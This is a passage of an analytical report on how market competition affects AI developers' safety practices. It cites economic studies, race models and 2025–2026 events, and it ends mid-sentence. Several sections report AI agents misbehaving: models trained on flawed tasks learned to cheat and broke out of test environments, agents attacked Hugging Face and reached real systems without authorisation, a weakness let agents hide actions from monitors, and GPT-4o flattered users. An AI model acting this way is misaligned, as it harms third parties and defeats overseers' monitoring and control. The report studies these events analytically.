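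The growth calculation applies to owners too. Suppose all capital earns 20% a year. People own nine tenths of it and spend half of what they earn, so their holdings grow by 10% a year. AI-run funds own the other tenth and reinvest everything, so theirs grow by 20%. After 25 years, people own only about half of all capital, although that half is worth almost 11 times their original holdings. This is the mildest form of relative disempowerment. If people spent only one percentage point of their 20% return, their share would take about 260 years to fall to half. A very rich society could live comfortably on a small part of its income, so people need not fall behind quickly.

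The example also requires funds that no person can cash in. AIs can't own property today, so a person or an institution normally has a claim to the money in an AI-run fund. Salib, Goldstein and Assadi propose giving AIs property rights to keep the peace, but this would remove that safeguard and allow AIs to outgrow people lawfully. Taxing AIs' wealth could slow this, but a heavy tax would weaken their reason to respect the system.

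People can give up influence over how their capital is used while still owning it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that AI will favour ever larger pools of capital, and that investors may earn the most by leaving all decisions to a few people or AI agents that pursue only returns. An investor who does this gets richer but no longer has a say in what her money is used to build. She could withdraw it, but she would have to accept a lower return and have enough information to know when to withdraw.

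Voters are the remaining check. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers the objection that such corporations could come to control much of the economy by arguing that the remedy is political, because people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. The 7.4% tax in the earlier example depends on this power, since owners have no reason to pay it voluntarily.

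Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters will keep their influence over governments that no longer need their work or taxes. They compare such governments to rentier states, which are funded by sources such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would help with poverty, but it would also make people dependent on a state that needed them less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should pass a tax on AI use before they lose their incentive to help citizens.

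That paper wrongly claims that most citizens of rentier states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich, and their governments have spent heavily on their citizens. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, because people there live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway is a counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and voters have kept control of the income. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when the state comes to depend less on its citizens in one way. But the Norwegian state still needs people to work, pay other taxes and staff its army, so it has not faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

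A country's voters could also require companies to keep people in charge of important decisions. That would protect human-run companies from AI-run rivals at home, since all would face the same rule, but the country could still fall behind others. In one of Critch's stories, countries with loose rules attract automated companies and boom, and stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence.

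A slower-growing country can still be a good place to live, as long as it can defend itself. The pressure to give AI control is strongest when it can't. Hendrycks gives the example of leaders at war who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain they would lose the war without them. They might reasonably accept the risk, and so might their enemies. Hanson's shared law would help them little, because no court can enforce it between countries fighting for survival.

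## When competition improved or worsened quality in other industries

The case for competition depends on buyers noticing poor quality and punishing sellers for it. Economists have tested whether this happens in hospitals, garages and research laboratories, and found that more competition sometimes improved quality and sometimes worsened it.

Experimental results are also mixed. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition changes how morally people behave. The teams submitted 95 designs, from which the organisers picked 45 at random and divided 18,123 online participants among them. On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally.

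The effect varied greatly between designs. Huber and colleagues estimate this variation at about 1.6 times the typical standard error, which measures how far chance alone would move one design's result. With about 400 people per design, half of them competing, the standard error is about 0.1 standard deviations, so the true effects would have a spread of about 0.16. If competition worsened behaviour by 0.1 on average, it would still improve behaviour in roughly a quarter of the designs. A researcher who ran only one design could easily draw the wrong conclusion about competition in general.

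The participants had no regular customers to lose, so the experiments can't show whether markets punish bad conduct. Studies of real industries can, and they also suggest why the results differ.

### Hospitals with negotiated and fixed prices

England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) has twice made its hospitals compete. The first attempt seems to have increased deaths among heart attack patients, and the second seems to have reduced them.

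From 1991, local health authorities bought care for the people in their area, and hospitals competed for the contracts, mainly on price. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) followed hospitals until 1999 and measured the competition each one faced based on the other hospitals within a 30-minute drive. The government promoted competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997, so the researchers could compare periods as well as places. Hospitals that faced more competition had higher death rates among heart attack patients but shorter waiting times. The researchers conclude that hospitals cut back on care that buyers couldn't observe in order to shorten waiting times, which buyers could observe.

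Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, also found higher death rates where hospitals faced more competition, though they describe the effect as small. Nobody published hospitals' death rates before 1999, so a health authority could hardly have moved its patients because of them.

In 2006 the government tried again, this time fixing the price of almost every treatment and requiring family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. An online booking system showed waiting times, and from 2007 a website also gave infection and death rates.

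An invented example shows why the fixed price matters. A hospital treats 1,000 patients at a cost of 4,500 each and receives a fixed 5,000 for each, so it earns 500,000. Better care would cost another 50 per patient and cut the margin from 500 to 450, so the hospital would need at least 1,112 patients to earn as much as before. If it has no rivals nearby, it can't attract many more patients and has no financial reason to improve. If it has several rivals nearby, and better care would bring in 15% more patients, it would earn 517,500. But if the hospital instead negotiates its price with a buyer who can't see the quality of care, it can save 50 per patient by making the care worse, lower its price by 50 and win contracts from its rivals while keeping the same margin.

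Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007, before and after the second reform. The reform applied everywhere at once but could make little difference to a hospital with no rivals nearby. They therefore tested whether death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

They measured competition with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' shares of patients. Two hospitals that treat half the patients each give an index of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and four equal hospitals give 0.25. A hospital may attract most of the patients in its area because it is good, which would confuse cause and effect, so the researchers used shares predicted from facts such as how far patients lived from each hospital.

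After the reform, a 10% lower index was associated with 2.46% fewer deaths among heart attack patients. At the average hospital, that would lower the death rate from 13.2% to about 12.9%. Hospitals with more competition didn't spend more than the others. The researchers found no such effect when they ran the same comparison between 2001 and 2003, before the reform. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that, in the version published in 2013, heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, and the lives saved were worth about $479 million a year.

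The evidence has weak points. The 2011 version covers only one year after the reform had taken full effect. Without adjustments for differences in patients and staff, the estimated effect on heart attack deaths in hospital is less than half as large and could be due to chance, though the estimates for other death rates are more robust. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect on infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA. Most of the US studies they review, which cover a public insurance programme that also pays fixed prices, found that competition improves quality, but one from Los Angeles found the opposite.

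Patients also had more choice and more information in the second English reform, so comparing the two can't show how much of the reversal came from fixing prices. Economic theory predicts that competition improves quality when the price is fixed above cost, but makes no general prediction when sellers set their own prices.

AI companies set their own prices, as the hospitals of the 1990s did. The resemblance is closest when a business buys a model for other people to use. An insurer that answers claimants with a chatbot knows what each reply costs and how quickly it arrives, but may not know how many claimants got bad advice. People who use a chatbot themselves can judge quality better, because they can try several in an afternoon. When the chatbots are free, the companies can't compete on price, so they have to compete on what users notice.

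Users may not notice how safe a model is. If buyers can compare models' coding scores but not how carefully a company tests for dangerous behaviour, the company has a reason to move staff from safety testing to coding. The hospitals of the 1990s similarly put waiting times ahead of care that nobody measured. An AI company can also change a model between purchases, so a buyer's past experience may be a poorer guide than it is with a hospital.

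The second reform suggests that buyers can sometimes protect people who have no choice. Ambulances take heart attack patients to the nearest hospital, so hospitals weren't competing for them. These patients seem to have benefited because hospitals improved their care in general while competing for other patients. Outsiders may benefit in the same way when AI developers compete to make their models more reliable, though probably not when the danger comes from agents still in testing.

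### Inspectors whose customers want leniency

New York State requires car owners to get their cars' exhaust emissions tested and leaves most of the testing to private garages. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study below. Garages therefore have to compete on quality, as English hospitals did after 2006, but owners of polluting cars prefer a garage that will pass them.

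*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. If a car failed, its owner was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The garage could then lose much more than the test fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such payments as gross profit.

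A garage's pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher for each extra rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, after adjustment for the area and the cars' model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival went with roughly one fewer failure in every 80. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had a rival that close. Those cars may account for a disproportionate share of pollution, because the worst 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions.

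Busy areas might have cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets indicators that become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators unset, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made this kind of cheating harder. If competition encouraged cheating, it should have affected the older cars more.

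| | Rise in pass rate per extra nearby rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All cars and garages | 0.089 |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | 0.254 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Established garages | 0.073 |
| Garages in their first year | 0.293 |

New garages, which have few regular customers and can't attract more with a low price, reacted about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did. Facilities that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when more garages were nearby. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, because the number of rivals near a garage isn't random. But differences between neighbourhoods alone wouldn't easily explain why the effect disappears for newer cars.

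The leniency persisted even though the state was looking for it. In 2010 the state audited every facility at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stricter emissions limits may not solve the problem either. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing immediately passed.

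The same pressure can be useful when customers want something harmless. In two studies that Bennett and colleagues review, car dealers and supermarkets kept more goods in stock when they faced more competition. In another, credit ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Bond issuers pay for the ratings and want high ones, but investors then have less accurate information.

Dishonesty caused by competition doesn't always do much harm. A study of US liver transplant centres found that competing centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. Since their rivals did the same, the final order was much the same as if everyone had been honest. The exaggerations cancelled out only because a place on a waiting list is relative, whereas pollution from one car doesn't offset pollution from another.

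In AI, the customer most like the owner of a polluting car is one who wants help with something harmful, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email. A developer whose model refuses may lose that customer to a competitor whose model complies. The results for new garages suggest that small companies with few customers and no reputation to protect would be most tempted to allow such requests. A new frontier developer is less likely to do so, because it has a much larger investment to lose than a new garage. Most customers also don't want to harm anyone, and some would avoid a company known for helping criminals.

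Developers can be in the car owner's position when they choose and pay the outside evaluator who tests their models. If a bad result would delay a release, an evaluator who depends on the developer for more work has a reason to be lenient. The credit rating study suggests that more evaluators could make this worse, as long as developers choose among them. But a driver hardly suffers from her own exhaust, whereas a fault that an evaluator overlooked can badly hurt the developer, so the developer has some reason to want an honest test, at least in private. Regulators could also check a handful of AI evaluators more closely than thousands of garages. Assigning evaluators to developers, or paying them from a common fund, would remove the main reason to be lenient, but developers then couldn't replace a bad evaluator.

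### Scientists racing to publish

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how this affects the quality of research on the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Of the fields discussed here, this research most resembles a technology race, because a team has to decide how much longer to keep improving its work while a rival may be about to finish.

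Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures such as its resolution and how well it fits the experimental data. As Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, scientists also report when they take a sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. The researchers could therefore see when several teams were working on the same protein, even if one published first.

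Protein structures that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition. Scientists finished them faster, and the results were of lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first, which suggests that the race was at least partly responsible, even if important proteins are also harder to study. Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971.

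How much a scientist should hurry depends on how much credit she loses by coming second. Suppose her work would earn 100 units of credit if she published now and 110 if she spent another month on it, with a 20% chance that a rival publishes during that month. If coming second earns nothing, waiting earns her 0.8 × 110 = 88 units on average, so she should publish now. If she loses only a fifth of the credit by coming second, waiting earns her 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 88 = 105.6 units on average, so she should take the extra month. In that case, she should publish now only if the chance of a rival publishing first is above about 45%.

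The smaller penalty is closer to what happens in this field. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein find that teams beaten to publication get about a fifth fewer citations, so the race is far from winner-take-all. It still seems to have lowered quality. Either the most promising proteins attract so many rivals that even a modest penalty is enough to make teams hurry, or scientists fear losing more than the penalty justifies.

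An AI developer deciding when to stop testing a model faces a similar choice, and the pressure would be greater than in structural biology if the winner took a larger share of the rewards. But developers release new models often, so a company that comes second this time may come first next time, whereas a team can't be first to publish a structure that another team has already published. AI developers also have paying customers who may leave if a rushed model works badly. Readers and reviewers may catch scientists' mistakes, but scientists' income doesn't depend on sales of each structure.

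Scientists can also return to a poor structure and improve it later, which let Hill and Stein estimate the cost of the damage. Many faults in AI models can be fixed later too, such as a tendency to make errors in long documents. But some faults do irreversible harm, and for those, hurrying could do much more damage than the evidence from science suggests.

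## How AI developers have behaved under competitive pressure

Since 2025, AI developers have weakened several safety promises and reportedly shortened some of their tests. In 2026 they also stopped parts of their training for weeks, at considerable cost.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most dangerous models need. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

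The reasoning behind this provision applies better to criminal misuse than to agents acting outside their instructions. A criminal whom ChatGPT refuses can already get help from the careless rival's model, so refusing him may prevent little harm. But a second developer with weak safeguards adds to the danger from agents, because its own agents could also act outside their instructions.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023 and that 11 other companies followed with similar policies. Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It removed that language on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are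 blazing ahead".

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change in more detail. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused for safety and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, much as North cuts its tests in the testing game because it expects South to do the same.

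The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The next version broadened this to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They add that the promise gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger expensive precautions or a pause.

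Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But it now only recommends, for the industry as a whole, the security needed to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. It has also made three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead |
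| All relevant rivals can make such a case | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to |
| A rival has a better precaution that costs no more to copy | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of the company's researchers. They also don't cover a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't promise to.

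A conditional promise can still work better than an unconditional one. If North and South each promised to test for as long as the other did, and could check on each other, a firm that cut its tests would soon see its rival do the same and would then earn 3 per release instead of 6. However, Anthropic's second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant rival. If there were four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four met it would be only 41%.

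Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more positively. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make promises it won't keep. They also value Anthropic's new commitment to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. They worry that other companies will weaken their promises without disclosing more in return.

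The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, with some citing conditions that depend on competitors. The race models would predict this, and the companies' own explanations support that account. But blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a promise was too expensive to keep, so the explanations can't establish the motive.

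### Speed inside the companies

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check some new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can be faster, but they may miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

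Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026 the company was producing practice tasks for its models faster than its systems could vet them. Developers use such tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well on them. If a task is badly designed, the model can learn to cheat. The company also says its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

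In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its practice tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. To test the effects of such flaws, its researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

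This experiment shows that haste in training can make a model more dangerous, but not that competition caused the haste. Anthropic doesn't say it was hurrying to keep up with anyone, and a company without rivals might also have expanded its training faster than its staff could check it.

Commercial pressure had a more visible effect on ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the model partly on users' approval of its answers, and that people in a small trial had liked the new version. Users' approval had encouraged the flattery, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. Public complaints then helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw it within days. Users could react that quickly because they saw the fault in their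 own conversations.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused several kinds of work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic then found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident in August.

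| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, after its own incidents | Higher-risk practice tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, after another incident in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

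Developers' pauses in training were often narrower than they sounded. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models, but Anthropic says it paused only the higher-risk tasks within that training. While its largest training run was on hold, OpenAI continued some smaller training under stricter controls.

The pauses still count against the claim that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, almost two weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own. In April, before any of these incidents, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. A company that cared only about keeping up with its rivals would have been reluctant to do this.

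But a developer may keep its lead despite a few weeks' delay. OpenAI's two timed pauses total 25 days. If its cheapest rivals were four months behind, as Doctorow says of the Chinese open models, even a complete stop for 25 days would have used about a fifth of that lead. The pauses would have been riskier against a rival a few weeks behind, though Anthropic was dealing with its own incidents at about the same time.

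The companies were also protecting themselves. An agent that can break into other companies can attack its own developer, and Anthropic cites the danger that its models could hack their way out of its systems as a reason for better security. Better security also protects its models from theft.

Some precautions continue to cost money after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. A rival that didn't monitor could run its models about 1.2 times as much on the same chips. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. It then made monitoring compulsory for all such runs with its more capable models, even though this raised its costs relative to less careful rivals.

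OpenAI stopped work again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had its own agents try to escape their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October.

Three weeks later, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The length of a pause is therefore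 a poor measure of how much it improved safety.

A developer that wants to be careful may also fail to notice a danger. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Neither a promise to pause nor the threat of losing customers will make a company pause over a fault it can't detect in its own model.

### Models that developers held back

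The policies were meant to make companies act before their agents attacked anyone, but the July pauses came after an attack. OpenAI acted earlier with Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. In early August, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI delayed its Astra model and notified the US government. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the model's danger level and said the company planned to release Astra soon but limit access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

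The delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny at the time. OpenAI showed restraint again in late September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. The company may also have expected such a model to sell badly.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported that he cited the delay while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. That position gave him a reason to present the delay as a sign that companies can be careful on their own.

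### Did customers or investors punish anyone?

OpenAI's reported revenue and valuation rose after its agents attacked another company, which suggests that market discipline was weak. The Business Times put its annual revenue rate above $40 billion in August, and unnamed sources put it near $70 billion by late September. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March.

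These figures rule out a collapse like Tylenol's, but not a smaller punishment. If the attack had cut OpenAI's revenue by 5% while a better model raised the rest by 30%, revenue would still have grown by 23.5%. The valuation is also only what OpenAI was asking for.

Economists usually look for such hidden effects with an event study. They compare a company's share price in the days around some news with the price they would expect given how the whole market moved. If a share that normally follows the market falls by 4% on a day when the market rises by 1%, they attribute a loss of about 5% to the news. This method needs a daily share price, which OpenAI did not have in July because it was not publicly traded.

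Microsoft's share price is a poor proxy for the attack's effect on OpenAI's value. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI would have been worth about $230 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. If the attack had cut that valuation by 10%, Microsoft would have lost $23 billion, less than 1% of its own $3 trillion value. Ordinary movements in the share price could easily hide a loss that small.

Insurance terms don't offer a clear comparison either. Insurers had filed thousands of exclusions for generative AI by mid-2026, so most were probably not a reaction to an attack in July. The largest developers also lack cover, which makes it hard to tell whether a careless one pays more.

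OpenAI's customers had little reason to react strongly when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of them lost nothing, and any who left would have had to find a supplier without similar problems. Anthropic, an obvious alternative, reported its own incidents within weeks.

Customers may punish a developer for being careful. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Customers notice immediately when a task stops halfway, but they won't notice an attack that the checks prevented, so they may switch to a rival with looser checks.

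### Ratings of safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has experts grade AI developers on their safety practices. For its July 2026 index, seven experts looked at 37 indicators, ranging from testing to whistleblower protection.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
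| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F |

Four of the eight companies rated both times got a worse grade and one got a better one. This could be due to chance, because if each of those five changes were equally likely to go up or down, at least four would go down about 19% of the time. The panel stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the pauses that followed.

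The companies the panel rated highest are among the best known in the industry. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a firm with more to lose takes more care, and the finding that New York's newest garages were the most lenient. But large companies can also afford more safety researchers, which may explain their ratings. The panel relies on published documents and a survey, which may favour companies that describe their precautions well. The ratings also reflect the panel's own standards, and some of its members campaign for stricter control of AI.

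No company scored above D+ on its plans to prevent a catastrophe. A company can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest overall grades, yet within two months both had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. This may be partly because they have very capable agents and look for such incidents.

### Separating competition from everything else

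Frontier AI has no comparison group like the English hospitals without nearby rivals, because every leading developer competes with the others. Companies behind the frontier differ in too many other ways to serve as one, including how dangerous their models are.

Other influences changed at the same time as competition. Anthropic moved engineers to security work in the same spring that its checks were not keeping up with its practice tasks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that five large developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Companies may therefore have disclosed more because of the law, even as competition led them to promise less.

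The attack on Hugging Face brought publicity, raised fears of new laws, and gave developers new information about what their agents could do. Any of these could explain the pauses, even if customers had no influence. More capable models need longer tests, so a developer that still spends the same number of weeks on testing may have become less careful.

Surprise releases would better show whether competition shortens testing. If developers published when they started and finished testing each model, researchers could check whether developers cut ongoing tests short after a rival unexpectedly released a model. A new law or staffing change is unlikely to coincide with a rival's surprise release every time, so a repeated pattern would be strong evidence that competition was the cause.

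## How much it is worth to be first

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, defines competitive pressure as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with its effort when its rivals' efforts stay the same. In a lottery, there is no pressure because effort makes no difference. Pressure is strongest when the competitors are level, and weak when one is so far ahead that neither side can change the result by trying a little harder.

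In Gan's model of the AI race, a one-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If two developers are level, gaining a month raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 51.9%. If a developer already has a 95% chance, an extra month raises it only to 95.3%. If winning is worth $100 billion more than coming second, the month is worth $1.9 billion to a developer in a level race and about $0.3 billion to the strong favourite.

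The size of the prize matters just as much. If winning were worth $1 billion more than coming second, the month would be worth $19 million in a level race, and a large developer could easily afford to spend that month on testing. Gan attributes an average of 65% of the race's added risk to the contest for the prize, but that figure depends on an assumed prize.

### Releasing too early

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out how large the advantage of being early must be before two firms release their AI technologies too soon. Their game has two periods:

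1. Each firm's technology has a probability λ of being unsafe. A number ρ measures how alike the two technologies are, from 0 if their risks are independent to 1 if both must be safe or both unsafe.
2. In the first period, each firm either releases its technology or tests it privately. A release shows everyone whether that technology is safe. A test detects an unsafe technology with probability β and never raises a false alarm.
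3. In the second period, a firm that released an unsafe technology withdraws it. A firm that tested decides whether to release.
4. If one firm released a safe technology early and the other joins it later, the early firm keeps a share *k* of the market, which is more than half.

A safe technology earns 1 per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its firm *L* in liability. Firms that share the market also share these amounts.

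If tests are perfect, a release teaches the firms nothing that a test wouldn't. Choi and colleagues also assume that releasing in the first period loses money on average, because the expected liability λ*L* is greater than the expected profit 1 − λ. If one owner controlled both firms, it would therefore test first. But a firm with a rival can gain market share by releasing early. If both periods count equally, an early release pays whatever the rival does when

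*P*(*k* − ½) > λ*L* − (1 − λ),

where *P* is the chance that both technologies are safe. The left side is the expected gain from a larger share in the second period, and the right side is the expected loss in the first.

Suppose each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe and ρ is 0.5. There is then a 72% chance that both are safe and an 8% chance that only a given firm's technology is safe. Suppose also that, with the paper's units multiplied by 100, a safe technology earns 100 per period, a disaster costs the firm 450, and the early firm keeps 75% of the market.

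A firm that releases alone expects to lose 10 in the first period (80 − 90). In the second period, it expects 0.72 × 75 = 54 from the shared market and 0.08 × 100 = 8 from having the market to itself, so it expects to earn 52 overall. If both firms test first, each expects 0.72 × 50 + 8 = 44. The table shows one firm's expected profit.

| | The rival tests first | The rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
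| This firm tests first | 44 | 26 |
| This firm releases early | 52 | 39 |

Both firms release early and earn 39 each, although they would have earned 44 each if both had tested. North and South were in the same position when they cut their safety tests.

If the early firm kept only 60% of the market, releasing early alone would earn it 41.2, so a firm that expected its rival to test would test too. But a firm that expected its rival to release early would earn 39 by doing the same and only 36.8 by testing. Both firms may then release early only because each expects the other to. In this example, that can happen when the early firm keeps between about 57% and 64% of the market. Both firms always release early above that range and always test below it.

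The fear of missing out depends on the assumption that two firms releasing together each bear half of the expected loss. This fits ordinary faults, which hurt a firm's own customers, better than it fits a catastrophe, because an agent that escapes control can do as much damage whether its developer has half the market or all of it. If each firm had to pay the full 450, a firm that released alongside its rival would lose 6 instead of earning 39. Only one of the two would then release early, even if the early firm got a 75% share.

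Firms are under more pressure to hurry when their technologies are similar. Similar technologies are more likely to both be safe, and being first gains a firm market share only if its rival also has a product to sell. The effect is small in this example. If the technologies were identical, the share above which both firms always release early would fall from about 64% to 62.5%.

Setting liability correctly doesn't solve the problem either. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm has the right incentives if the share of the damage it pays equals the share of the benefit it receives. If buyers gain as much as the firm does, it should pay half, or 450 for a disaster that does 900 of damage. But with that liability, the two firms in the example would still release early, at a cost of 10 to themselves and 20 to society as a whole.

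### Waiting for someone else to go first

When tests are imperfect, an early release gives both firms useful information, and each may prefer the other to take the risk. Suppose both firms have the same technology, which has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a disaster costs 600. Tests detect 70% of unsafe technologies, and the firm that releases first keeps 55% of the market.

A firm that releases alone expects to earn 4 (80 − 120 + 0.8 × 55). Its rival watches, joins only if the technology is safe, and expects to earn 36 (0.8 × 45). If both test, each expects 9.4, because a test can miss the danger. That is more than the 4 from releasing alone, so neither goes first, although together they would earn 40 if one did and only 18.8 if both test.

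The public may still be better off if both firms wait. In this model, releasing an unsafe technology is certain to cause a disaster, whereas testing might prevent it. Choi and colleagues find that if a disaster would do enough damage and the two periods count equally, society does best if neither firm releases early. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does more harm. If the firm can't, releasing the technology is a poor way to learn about the danger.

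The researchers then set the liability equal to one period's profit from a safe technology and examine how the outcome changes as the technology becomes riskier. If the early firm keeps 75% of the market, their formulas give these ranges:

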